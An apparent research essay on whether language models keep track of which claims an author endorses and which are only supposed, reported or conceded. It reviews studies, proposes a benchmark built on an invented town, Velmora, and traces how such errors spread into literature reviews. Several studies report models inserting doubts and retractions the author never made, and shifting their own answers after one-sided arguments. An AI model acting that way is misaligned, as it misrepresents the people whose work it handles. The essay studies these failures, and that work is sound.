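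A model that tries cases one at a time has to discharge each assumption before making the next. When it moves from "suppose x is even" to "suppose x is odd", it has to drop everything that depended on x being even. The counts show that models often reason this way, but they don't measure how often models drop the right claims. Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary error-checking is a poor guide here, because a false step that follows from a deliberately false assumption is not a mistake.

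Final answers are also a poor guide to whether the steps are sound. In the models trained to reason at length, 79.6 percent of the faulty steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. Faulty steps matter less to someone who wants only the answer than to someone who asked for an extended argument, who will read the steps and may use them.

### What a proof checker enforces

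OpenAI's October 2026 release contains far more demanding reasoning. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, the release consisted of 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

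Such a check enforces the rules for discharging suppositions. Lean would reject a proof that used line 6 of the worked example after line 8, because line 6 is not available there. If a proof never discharges a supposition, the supposition must appear as a condition in the theorem or as a declared axiom in the code. The papers therefore show that current models can handle suppositions correctly throughout long and difficult proofs. They provide less evidence about how often models do this unaided, since a model with access to a checker can discard failed attempts and try again.

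Lean checks the theorem in the code, which may not be the one in the paper. Xena gives an example of a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

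Translating prose into code also requires making the scope of each supposition explicit. In *ProofGap* (2026), a model marks the scope of each step, for instance by adding that a claim about x holds for every real number x. A program then checks that every such variable falls within a marked scope and that nothing else in the proof has changed. This check does not establish whether the author meant every real number or one particular number.

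### Developing someone else's case in prose

Essays don't use brackets to mark where an assumption applies, and no program rejects a paragraph that treats a conceded point as established. Researchers have instead looked at what models add when they write arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,381 essays by five models with 1,487 human responses to the same debates in *The New York Times* and *Boston Review*.

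Models often built a concession into their main claim. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models granted that basic hygiene matters and then recommended moderation, while only two of nine human writers made the same argument. In the newspaper's yes-or-no debates, 63.4 percent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1 percent of the human essays.

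Kim and colleagues also labelled the role of each paragraph, including counterclaims, rebuttals and concessions. In the newspaper debates, supporting paragraphs came right before a proposal 29.4 percent of the time in models' essays and 12.3 percent of the time in people's. People more often followed one supporting paragraph with another. The labels show where a writer concedes a point, but not whether the writer later relies on that point as if they believed it.

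In the condition closest to extending an argument, the models received a human writer's main claim, short biography and tone, and wrote the essay. When five models wrote for the same person, only 6.8 percent of their supporting reasons were unique, meaning that they didn't overlap substantially with any other reason in the sample. When one model wrote for different people, the figure was 18.4 percent. Among human writers who shared a main claim, it was 41.0 percent. A model asked to develop the wage-subsidy argument may therefore add a stock reason that the argument's author might reject, such as that subsidies distort markets.

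### Doubts the author never raised

Models can also make an author sound less committed to a claim than the original text did. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9 percent of the authors' claims and softened another 38 percent. No other model retracted more than 1 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 0.4 percent and softened 12 percent. These rates depend on a model judge, and other judges agreed only partly about which claims had been retracted.

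How often models added unsupported doubts depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added any. Doubts were most common when they told the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns, but a request for scientific accuracy also produced many.

Many of GPT-6 Astra's retractions were justified. Two PhD students compared its revisions with the full papers. Both called 18 of the changes retractions, and of those, both judged 13 warranted and one unnecessary. One of the unnecessary changes they found was to a conclusion about summaries in the journal *eLife*. The paper's data supported the conclusion, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

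Even a justified retraction can misrepresent what an author endorses. Someone revising their own paper can read the change and accept it. But if a model makes the same change while developing another person's argument, readers will think that person doubts the claim. This is a missed endorsement, and the model could avoid it by presenting the doubt as its own.

Model judges may encourage the habit. Two models gave higher scores to paragraphs written with a reviewer's concerns in mind, and removing only the unsupported qualifications lowered their scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Four human readers found the versions GPT-6 Astra wrote with a reviewer in mind harder to read than the ones it only polished, and thought the authors sounded less certain.

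*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) describes a related problem. When GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short business drafts into reports, it sometimes denied, on the author's behalf, a claim that the draft had never made. For example, one draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five, and the model's report added that delivering the technology would not by itself prove the project a success.

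Chang tried several remedies, with another model counting the results:

| Method | Defensive additions | Draft's claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to expand the draft | 59 | 80% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 78% |
| Permission to disregard doubts and claims not in the draft | 1 | 96% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 93% |

With the instruction to avoid defensive writing, the reports contained 51 unsupported facts, compared with two after the plain request. Chang recommends a system with a separate reviewer, filter and writer, in which the writer sees only the objections worth answering. But a single sentence about what to disregard did slightly better on both measures in the table, so the system is worth using mainly when the report should answer some objections.

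Chang also tried showing the writer model every objection, with an estimate of how likely a reader was to raise it and an instruction to ignore the unlikely ones. An objection estimated at 10 percent still ended up in a report. As with an undischarged supposition, the claim still influenced the model despite the instruction to disregard it.

### Does an argument change the model's own answer?

A user may ask a model to set out one side of a dispute and then ask what the model itself thinks. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested whether one-sided arguments affect the model's own answer, using five models and 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions. Each question came with several one-sentence arguments for the same side. The prompt either listed them in a paragraph or presented them as a dialogue in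 which the model had already agreed with each one.

Without the arguments, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 10 percent of the questions. With them, it answered "yes" to 43 percent, whether they were presented as a paragraph or a dialogue. For gpt-oss-120b, the share of "yes" answers rose from 13 to 60 percent with the paragraph but only to 17 percent with the dialogue. When models were asked to answer "I agree" or "I disagree" instead, the dialogue was usually more effective than the paragraph. But when they were given the view and asked to confirm it with "yes" or "no", nearly all answers stayed neutral.

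Replacing the arguments with ones from other questions weakened the effect, so the models' answers depended at least partly on what the arguments said and not just on a tendency to please the user. Changing an answer in response to relevant arguments can be reasonable, and Cisneros-Velarde did not present these as suppositions, so the shift is not in itself a failure to discharge an assumption. It would be one if the user had asked the model to grant the arguments only for the sake of discussion and the model still relied on them when giving its own view.

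## How to test the distinction

Most studies so far test one part of this ability. Some vary a claim's wording, some vary its plausibility, and others look only at summaries or quotations. A test of the whole ability would keep the claim the same, change whether the author assumes it for the argument or endorses it, and check whether the model's own writing changes to match.

### Matched passages

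Consider a claim about an invented town, Velmora: closing its bridge lengthened journeys to work. No model can have learned this in training, but it sounds plausible. Replacing "lengthened" with "shortened" makes it implausible and leaves everything else alone. Researchers can then put each version in five frames:

| Frame | Passage | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Closing the bridge lengthened journeys to work. The council should pay for extra buses. | Yes |
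| Supposed | Suppose closing the bridge lengthened journeys to work. The council should then pay for extra buses. | No |
| Reported | The bus company says that closing the bridge lengthened journeys to work. It wants the council to pay for extra buses. | No |
| Conceded | Even if closing the bridge lengthened journeys to work, the council should not pay for extra buses. | No |
| Rejected | Closing the bridge did not, as many think, lengthen journeys to work. The council need not pay for extra buses. | No |

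Some of the asserted passages should use "although", which endorses the claim, unlike "even if", so that a model can't pass by treating every concession as unendorsed. Others should apply "suppose" to a different claim. In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2021) found that BERT, an early language model, relied on such shortcuts when trained to judge whether authors present events as factual. It scored well on most of seven datasets by learning which surface patterns usually go with which answer, but failed when the context made the usual answer wrong. Varying the wording, as Du and colleagues did with ten templates for each of their 19 types, makes such shortcuts harder.

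Researchers can vary the distance between "Suppose" and the claim by putting several neutral sentences about Velmora either between the two or at the end of the passage. Both versions then have the same length and nearly the same words. If the gap is long, researchers should check that human readers still read the claim as part of the supposition.

Five frames, two levels of plausibility and three distances give 30 passages per topic. The model summarizes, quotes from and continues each passage, each time in a new conversation so that it can't compare versions. Fifty topics would give 1,500 passages and 4,500 outputs.

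The quotation task could ask for the author's words about journeys to work. If the model quotes only "closing the bridge lengthened journeys to work" from the version where the author merely supposes this, it presents the claim as one the author endorses. Including "Suppose" in the quotation avoids this error. Continuations are harder to set up, because a model can correctly go on reasoning under a supposition. The prompt could ask for a further paragraph that relies only on what the author holds to be true, but this also alerts the model to the distinction, so the model may do better than in ordinary use.

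### Four measures

For each output, a grader decides whether it presents the claim as the author's view. Four measures follow:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Endorsement error rate | Share of passages without endorsement where the output presents the claim as endorsed |
| Missed endorsement rate | Share of asserted passages where the output presents the claim as merely supposed, reported or doubtful |
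| Discrimination | Share presented as endorsed when the author asserts the claim, minus the share when the author only assumes it |
| Plausibility gap | Share of assumed claims presented as endorsed when they are plausible, minus the share when they are implausible |

Researchers have to count both endorsement errors and missed endorsements, because a model that gives the same kind of answer every time can avoid either one while having a discrimination of 0. A model that always writes "The passage considers whether closing the bridge lengthened journeys" never makes an endorsement error, but it misses every endorsement. One that always writes "The author believes that closing the bridge lengthened journeys" catches every endorsement, but it makes an endorsement error whenever the author only assumes the claim.

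Outputs that leave out the claim altogether need a separate count. If every output mentions it, discrimination equals 1 minus the two error rates.

Reporting the endorsement error rate for each frame is also useful, because an average over all the frames could hide that a model handles "suppose" well but misses most rejections.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a model summarizes 100 passages that assert a claim, 100 that assume a plausible claim and 100 that assume an implausible one. Every summary mentions the claim.

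| Passages | Presented as endorsed |
|---|---|
| Asserted | 95 of 100 |
| Assumed, plausible | 24 of 100 |
| Assumed, implausible | 8 of 100 |

The endorsement error rate is (24 + 8)/200 = 16 percent, and the missed endorsement rate is 5 percent. Discrimination is 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79. The plausibility gap is 24 − 8 = 16 percentage points.

With only 100 passages in each group, the gap is uncertain. Its standard error is

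√(0.24 × 0.76/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.051,

and 1.96 times this is about 10 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 6 to 26 points. Four times as many passages would halve its width.

This calculation assumes that the passages are independent, but passages on the same topic aren't. In an experiment with teams of AI agents, Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found a correlation of 0.39 between the scores of runs that used the same scenario. If each group here had five passages on each of 20 topics, and scores within a topic were as closely correlated, the interval would be 1.6 times as wide. It would run from about 0 to 32 points, so the gap might not be real. Adding topics would therefore help more than adding passages on the same topics.

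Even a real gap doesn't show whether plausibility makes the model worse at telling the frames apart or only more likely to attribute claims to authors in both frames. The same question arose about belief bias. To answer it, researchers have to split the asserted passages by plausibility too. Suppose the 95 correct summaries cover 49 of the 50 plausible claims and 46 of the 50 implausible ones. On the simple threshold model, asserted and assumed passages are then about 2.8 standard deviations apart for both kinds of claim, so plausibility has only made the model more likely to attribute claims to authors. If the rate had been 95 percent for both kinds, the distances would have been 2.35 for plausible claims and 3.05 for implausible ones, so the frames would have been harder to tell apart when the claims were plausible. Fifty passages of each kind are far too few to distinguish these cases.

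### How certain is the speaker?

All these measures depend on knowing what the author endorses. Researchers decide this when they write the Velmora passages, but they should still check that readers agree. They could use the rating method from *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019), a collection of 1,200 short passages from news articles, fiction and telephone conversations. In each passage, a verb such as "know" or "think" introduces a claim, and the verb falls under a negation, a question, an "if" or a word such as "might". At least eight people rated each passage in response to a prompt of the form "Tell us how certain the speaker is that...", on a scale from −3 (certain that the claim is false) through 0 (not certain either way) to +3 (certain that it is true).

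Each set of eight passages also included two with an obvious answer. In one, a speaker says that Tess was happy to cross the finish line, and raters had to answer +2 or +3 when asked whether she crossed it. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed either check. The same cutoff could apply to endorsement, so that a passage counts as asserting its claim only if its ratings average at least +2. A claim the author rejects should score near −3, and one the author only supposes should score near 0 unless the author goes on to refute it.

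In about two thirds of the 982 passages that de Marneffe and colleagues analyzed, some raters thought the speaker was committed to the claim and others did not. In one conversation, a speaker says that a man who had taken steroids stopped exercising and "it all turned to fat". The other speaker replies, "I didn't know it did that." Five raters scored the second speaker's certainty at 0, four gave positive scores and three gave negative ones. The average is exactly 0, the same as if all 12 had agreed that the speaker was uncommitted. A test therefore needs the individual ratings, which de Marneffe and colleagues have published, as well as the average.

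The verb alone did not determine the ratings either. Everyone gave +3 to "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds", but "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25. An answer key built from a list of words would treat "know" the same way in both sentences and get one of them wrong.

The CommitmentBank also offers a way to measure plausibility. For 558 passages, other people rated the same claim after seeing only the sentences before the crucial one. For the Velmora test, people could rate each claim without any passage. Researchers should also ask the model the same question, because the plausibility gap concerns the model's expectations, which may differ from people's.

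### Whose belief?

FactBank, a collection of 208 news documents, records when an author and a source disagree, which a seven-point scale for the speaker cannot do. *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) describes how trained annotators labelled 8,837 events in it, such as visits, sales and deaths, with how certain each relevant source was that the event had happened. One sentence reads "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy." The leaders present the claim that everything was OK as fact, the newspaper presents it as false, and the article's author takes no position.

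To help annotators decide, Saurí and Pustejovsky gave them tests that involve adding a second sentence. "Iraq has agreed to allow Soviets in Kuwait to leave" can be followed by a description of their flight home or by a statement that most of them decided to stay, so the author has not said whether they left. A grader can use the same method on the Velmora passages. An author can add "In fact, it did not" without contradiction after writing "Suppose closing the bridge lengthened journeys", but not after asserting that it did.

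With these instructions, two annotators reached an agreement of 0.82 on the final labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier scheme for labelling certainty, with different categories, reached only 0.15, then 0.41 after its instructions became stricter. Training and clear definitions seem to help a lot, though they may also teach annotators to read differently from other people. According to Jiang and de Marneffe, FactBank's annotators treated an event after "say" as uncertain for the author, while untrained readers with minimal instructions often treated it as fact. Readers may believe a report because they trust its source, without thinking that the author vouches for it. The question should therefore be about what the author endorses rather than what happened.

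### Passages with no single right reading

Saurí and Pustejovsky examined annotators' disagreements in a tenth of FactBank and found that around two thirds came from real ambiguity, so better training of annotators couldn't remove them. Often it was unclear where a report ended, as in the earlier example about firms that hire subsidized workers.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests for language models, includes only the CommitmentBank passages on which more than 80 percent of raters agreed, 557 of the 1,200. This makes scoring easier, but it also means the test doesn't penalize a model for always picking one definite reading.

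A better test would keep the ambiguous passages but score them separately from the four measures, which need a correct answer. If half of the readers think the author endorses a claim, a summary should get credit for leaving the question open and lose credit for settling it either way.

### Can a language model do the grading?

Reading 4,500 outputs by hand would be tedious, so researchers will probably use a model as the judge. That judge may have the same fault as the model it grades. In the invented example, suppose the judge misses half of the endorsement errors on plausible claims and none of those on implausible ones. It would count 12 and 8 errors instead of 24 and 8, and the measured gap would fall from 16 points to 4.

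The researchers already know whether each passage's author endorses the claim or only assumes it, so the judge needs to see only the output and decide whether it presents the claim as the author's own view. The judge then can't misread the original passage, but if it overlooks the word "supposes" in a summary, it will count a correct summary as an endorsement error.

Rodrigues's experiment shows how treating a reported claim as an endorsed one can distort a result. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them, the booking agent, had instructions naming the wrong destination. A model judge listed every fact that an agent's output contradicted. When the agents could read one another's full outputs, the judge's error score rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues at first concluded that the wrong destination was spreading from agent to agent. But the judge had also counted as errors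 sentences like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", which correctly report another agent's mistake.

Rodrigues then had three models from different companies relabel the same outputs. For each fact, they labelled whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to somebody else, asserted the right value or did not mention the fact. They had to support either of the first two labels with an exact quotation. With only asserted errors counted, the increase of 0.265 became a decrease of 0.021, too small to distinguish from no change. The booking agent's two teammates had produced 50 outputs after seeing the wrong destination. The three models labelled 49 of these as attributing it to another source and none as asserting it.

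When Rodrigues added the attributed values back in, the new labels also showed a large increase (0.200), so the main problem was the question the original judge was given. A judge asked "Does this summary contain the claim?" will make the same mistake with the Velmora passages.

It is less clear whether the new labels are right. The three judges agreed well with one another (0.763 on a scale like FactBank's), but three models can misread a text in the same way, and no person had yet checked their labels. In later trials with two Claude models as judges, the result depended on how Rodrigues combined their answers. Asserted errors fell by 0.051 when an error counted only if both judges marked it, and rose by 0.016 when one judge was enough.

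Adding more judges does not solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that judges disagree about whether sources support claims, and argues that a majority vote is still not tied to correct answers unless people supply some. Rodrigues's plan for a human check would suit the Velmora test too. Under that plan, someone other than the researcher labels 120 outputs without using a model, and Rodrigues may describe the judges' score as checked against a human only if agreement on asserted errors reaches 0.60. The Velmora sample should include many plausible suppositions, because a shared fault would do the most harm in those cases.

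Judges also have biases unrelated to endorsement. Onweller and colleagues cite research in which judges favored texts because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them, and even reasoning models had such biases. When a judge compares two texts, researchers should show it both orders, as Belem and colleagues did in their study of certainty. When a judge grades one output at a time, researchers can swap the order of the answer options instead. They can also use a judge from a different company than the model under test.

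### Multiple-choice questions or free writing?

A multiple-choice question would avoid most of these grading problems. After each passage, the model could choose whether its author asserts, supposes, reports, concedes or rejects the claim, and a simple program could mark the answers. But the model would then have a hint about what to look for, which it wouldn't get from a user who asks for a summary.

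The format can also affect the answer. Du and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question in both directions because the models tended to favor "no". Jhang compared asking for a single probability with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. The second format made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In some configurations, the estimates also changed much less in response to new information.

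A model's answers about a text may not match what it writes next. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes asking a model for an estimate from letting it continue a sequence of outcomes, and notes that the results can differ. Similarly, a model might correctly answer that Velmora's author only supposes the claim, then write a summary that asserts it.

The best test would therefore use both a direct question and a summary, in separate conversations. If a model answers the question correctly but its summaries misstate what the author endorses, it can recognize which claims are only assumed but fails to make this clear in its own writing. A better prompt might then be enough to fix the summaries. If the model gets both wrong, it has probably misread the passage.

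### What existing benchmarks cover

Several existing datasets and experiments cover parts of this design:

| Source | Frames | Same claim in each frame? | Is plausibility varied? | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBank | Asserted, reported, denied, hedged, conditional | No | No | Labels |
| CommitmentBank | Claims after verbs such as "know", under "if", "might", negation or a question | No | Not deliberately, but people rated it for 558 passages | A rating or label |
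| Basmov and colleagues | Asserted, denied, doubtful, conditional | Yes | Yes | A short answer |
| Du and colleagues | 19 types, including asserted, supposed and reported | Yes | No, all claims are false | Yes or no |
| Jhang | Presented as fact or reported | Yes | No | A probability |
| Man and colleagues | True only under a condition | No | No | A shortened text |

Of these datasets, only FactBank systematically labels both the author's position and the positions of people the author mentions. Most of its successors label only the author's. MAVEN-Fact, the largest of them that *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) describes, has more than 112,000 events in five categories. Labels for the author's position alone can be used to detect endorsement errors, but not to check whether a model has attributed a claim to the right source.

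Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested seven models on FactBank without training them for the task. The best score for the author's beliefs was 78.9 out of 100, and the best for the beliefs of other sources was 25.3. The second score exaggerates the difficulty, because a model had to match FactBank's event, source and label exactly. Of the 326 errors behind that score, 150 came from missing an event or marking one that FactBank does not count. Another 123 involved the wrong source, often because the model named the author instead of the person whose view the author was reporting. That is the kind of confusion behind endorsement errors, although some of the 123 were only unresolved pronouns. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

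Basmov and colleagues come closest to testing frames and plausibility together, but each of their texts is a single sentence and each answer is a few words. Man and colleagues use texts long enough to separate a claim from its condition, but they test no frames other than conditions.

None of these tests has a model summarize, quote or continue passages that vary both the frame and the plausibility of the same claim. None compares a claim that an author grants with "even if" to the same claim asserted, or moves "suppose" further from the claim it governs. Researchers could fill some of these gaps with little effort by having models summarize FactBank's articles and grading the summaries against its existing labels. But the articles have been available to researchers since 2009, so they may be in models' training data. New passages about places like Velmora would avoid that problem.

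## What the failures mean for research assistance

Researchers use language models to find, summarize and compare papers, so an endorsement error in one summary can end up in a published review. The harm depends on how the researcher uses the summary and whether anyone checks it against the original text.

### One error in a literature review

Suppose someone reviewing 12 papers on whether wage subsidies raise employment asks a model to extract each paper's main claim. Six authors conclude that subsidies do raise employment, and six, including one who makes the wage-subsidy argument, conclude that they do not. The model gets 11 of the 12 claims right.

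| Step | What happens to the twelfth paper | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model takes "wage subsidies raise employment" from the sentence that begins with "Suppose" | An apparent finding |
| Storage | The reviewer's spreadsheet has columns for the claim, paper and year, but none for the frame | A claim next to the paper's title |
| Counting | The reviewer sorts the papers by claim | Seven papers for, five against |
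| Citation | The review says "Most studies find that wage subsidies raise employment" and cites the paper | A published sentence with a real reference |

Moving one paper to the other side changes the margin by two, so a six-to-six tie has become a seven-to-five majority. Rereading the spreadsheet can't reveal the mistake, because the word "suppose" was never copied into it. A missed endorsement would do less damage here, since recording the author as undecided would make the count six to five.

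*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a similar failure as the most important one in AI-written reviews. In this failure, a review confidently combines several papers into a claim none of them makes. Common quality scores don't detect it because a text can score well by looking like a review.

People treated suppositions as findings long before they used AI for research. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped 675 citations among 242 papers about the role of the protein beta amyloid in a muscle disease. The distortions included the "conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone", and some grant applicants used the resulting belief to justify their requests.

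Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced two claims through 3,693 documents: that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70 percent of freshwater withdrawals. About 80 percent of the citation paths for the crop figure, and 60 percent for the water figure, ended in a document that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. Along 9 percent of the paths, a hedged or approximate figure became a plain fact, and along about 8 percent, a plain fact became hedged or approximate. The people citing these figures strengthened and weakened them almost equally often, whereas most models in Belem and colleagues' tests strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

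### How small risks add up

Suppose a claim passes through three steps, such as extraction, shortening and drafting, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing the frame. If no step restores a lost frame, the chance that it is missing at the end is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or 14.3 percent.

A review that draws on 40 supposed claims would then misreport about six of them. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since the real rate will vary with the model, the text and the task.

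The steps may not be independent either. The total would be only 5 percent if all three failed on the same claims, and 15 percent if they never failed on the same claim. A lower total can still be worrying, because the errors may be concentrated in the most plausible claims, which a reviewer is least likely to question. Suppose one assumed claim in ten is so plausible that each step has a 50 percent chance of treating it as endorsed, and the steps never make this mistake with the other nine. Each step still fails 5 percent of the time on average, and the total falls to 8.75 percent, but the chance of an error on each plausible claim is 87.5 percent.

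Repeating the same task may also add less risk each time, as it did when models repeatedly paraphrased scientific sentences.

### Where the errors matter most

Conditional forecasts are easy to misreport because they often contain a precise number that looks like a measurement. The earliest source that Puy and colleagues found for the crop figure was a forecast that 40 percent of the grain supply in 2000 would have to come from irrigation. It depended on assumptions about land use and yields and covered only grain, not all crops. Only one document in the network cited it, so it probably did little to spread the belief. But a summary that dropped its assumptions would produce much the same claim.

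Philosophers may spend most of an essay developing a view to show that it has absurd consequences. Theorists also explore premises they doubt, as when an economist works out what would happen if every worker knew about every vacancy. In both cases, the most prominent claim may not be one the author endorses.

In law, whether a court decided a point or only assumed it can determine what the case can be cited for. A court may assume that a contract was valid and still dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. A lawyer who cited the judgment as proof that such contracts are valid would be relying on a point the court never decided. Judgments also set out the losing side's arguments, sometimes at length.

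Reviews that count authors for and against a claim are vulnerable for a different reason. Their data are the authors' positions, so if a model gets one wrong, no later measurement or calculation will expose the mistake.

The harm is small when a researcher only wants a list of papers to read, or wants to collect possible arguments regardless of who holds them. It is also small when the user can test a claim directly, for instance by running code. The risk is fairly low for instruction manuals and clinical guidelines, since they contain few suppositions. It is higher than it may seem for experimental papers, because their introductions and discussions often contain hypotheses as well as results.

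### How often do researchers check?

Surveys differ on how many researchers use AI. *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, a press release from the publisher Wiley, bases its 84 percent figure on a survey of 2,430 researchers in August 2025. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, from the publisher Elsevier, puts use at work at 58 percent, up from 37 percent the year before. It also gives figures for particular uses, including 61 percent for finding and summarizing new studies and 51 percent for literature reviews.

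Many researchers say they check AI output. In a survey of more than 400 professionals, mostly in research and related industries, 52 percent said they always verify it, according to Library Learning Space. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, surveyed 94 researchers about citations, and 86.7 percent reported verifying them. Yet 13 of the 75 AI users admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and Xu and colleagues suspect respondents overstated their diligence. Peer review may not make up for this, since 23 of the 30 reviewers in the survey said they did not check references thoroughly.

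Usage logs avoid the problem of self-reporting but can miss some checks. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analyzed 258,935 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its tools writes reports with citations. Users followed a link to a paper's page from 5.5 percent of the reports that a model judge rated high quality and from 3.8 percent of those it rated low quality. But they could also open supporting excerpts inside the report, or find the paper some other way. Users opened excerpts 27 percent more often on their fourth query than on their first, so people seem to check more as they get used to the tool.

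In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), some interviewees who work with research evidence said they compared AI output with the original publications after finding invented papers and inaccurate summaries. One had stopped using AI to look for literature. Several said summaries were hard to check without links to the relevant passages.

An endorsement error in an AI summary could make a relevant paper look irrelevant, and then nobody would read far enough to find the error. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a project in which two researchers assessed 280 papers and corrected the AI summaries by hand, but read at most the abstract and the summary for papers that seemed less relevant. Letting a model choose which papers to read would not necessarily help. The researchers and Claude each selected 31 papers as the most relevant, and only six appeared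 on both lists.

### What a link to the source can catch

Xu and colleagues' automatic citation checker looks for a paper with nearly the same title as the one cited, which exposes invented references. It would pass the citation in the wage-subsidy review because the cited paper exists.

CAMS, a system Guan (2026) designed in *Attributable by Construction*, goes further by linking every sentence in a summary of several documents to the original words. A model breaks each document into short claims and copies a supporting quotation for each, which a program then finds in the document. The system merges equivalent claims from different documents and writes the summary.

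Three graduate students checked 255 claims from CAMS and the same number from each of two other systems:

| What the system cites | Average checking time per claim | Claims judged fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 31 seconds | 68% |
| Short spans of text | 14 seconds | 82% |
| Short spans tied to extracted claims (CAMS) | 9 seconds | 89% |

CAMS therefore cut checking time by a factor of 3.4, but 17 of the 22 seconds saved per claim came from citing short spans, which the second system also does. CAMS takes about 65 seconds more computing time per summary than the system that cites passages, so it saves time overall if a reader checks at least three claims in a summary.

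But the students could see only the cited words, and their instructions told them to disregard anything else the article might say. This is a good test of whether a quotation supports a claim, but a checker can't tell from it whether the quotation depends on a supposition made earlier in the article.

For example, an author might write "Imagine a country that pays half of every wage" and, a page later, "Youth unemployment falls to 4 percent." If a summary reports the fall as a fact and links to the second sentence, the link is correct and the words match. The checker will approve the claim in a few seconds, although the country doesn't exist. Showing a little more text may not help. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with summaries in which analysts saw the linked sentence and one sentence on either side, which would still leave out the word "Imagine".

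The extracting model may also receive a claim without its supposition, because CAMS divides long documents into chunks of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, with a small overlap. CAMS instructs the model to make each claim understandable by itself by restoring missing subjects, times and places, but Guan does not mention an instruction to restore suppositions. The model got even the listed details wrong in 12 percent of the claims that people examined.

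Merging claims from different papers could make an endorsement error look better supported. If CAMS stored "wage subsidies raise employment" without its frame, it could combine the claim with a real finding from another paper and cite both. CAMS also treats the number of documents behind a claim as a sign of importance, so the error could make the claim more prominent. Guan tested CAMS only on English news, which probably contains fewer long suppositions than philosophy or economic theory.

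### Showing evidence for and against

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested an interface of the same name with 15 students. The interface divides a sentence in an AI answer into separate claims and shows excerpts that support or contradict each one. It also marks whether a paper reports its own evidence or cites someone else's, and readers can follow second-hand evidence to its source.

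Each student spent ten minutes examining one claim with this interface and ten minutes examining another with a tool for asking questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. An outside grader, who didn't know which tool the students had used for each claim, gave an average score of 4.00 to the rewritten claims they had examined with Attribution Gradients and 2.87 to those they had examined with the other tool. The average scores for faithfulness to the evidence were the same.

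Readers could open each excerpt in the original paper, and six clearly read other parts of it. Someone might discover an earlier supposition this way, but the study did not test whether anyone would.

The interface also depends on a model to decide what counts as evidence. The instructions exclude hypotheses, speculation and authors' opinions. This should keep out many suppositions if the model can recognize them, but whether it can is in doubt. The rule would also be too strict for a philosophical essay, where the reader wants to know the author's opinion. The labels "support" and "contradict" don't show who holds a claim, so an excerpt in which an author describes an opponent's view could appear as support.

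### Recording who holds each claim

A reviewer can guard against these problems by recording how an author uses a claim along with the claim itself. *Micropublications* proposed something similar for biomedical research: a format that links each claim to the statements and data behind it, so that readers can trace the grounds for it. For endorsement, four more pieces of information would help:

| Field | Entry for the wage-subsidy argument |
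|---|---|
| Claim | Wage subsidies raise employment |
| Holder | Defenders of the subsidies, not the author |
| Frame | Supposed and reported, then rejected |
| Scope | In force from "Suppose" until "so", except for "They did not" |
| Passage that settles it | "so the subsidies do not raise employment" |

The last field should contain the words that show the author's position, even if they are pages away from the claim. In the example about youth unemployment, it would contain "Imagine a country that pays half of every wage". If the author's position remains unclear, the reviewer should say so instead of choosing a side.

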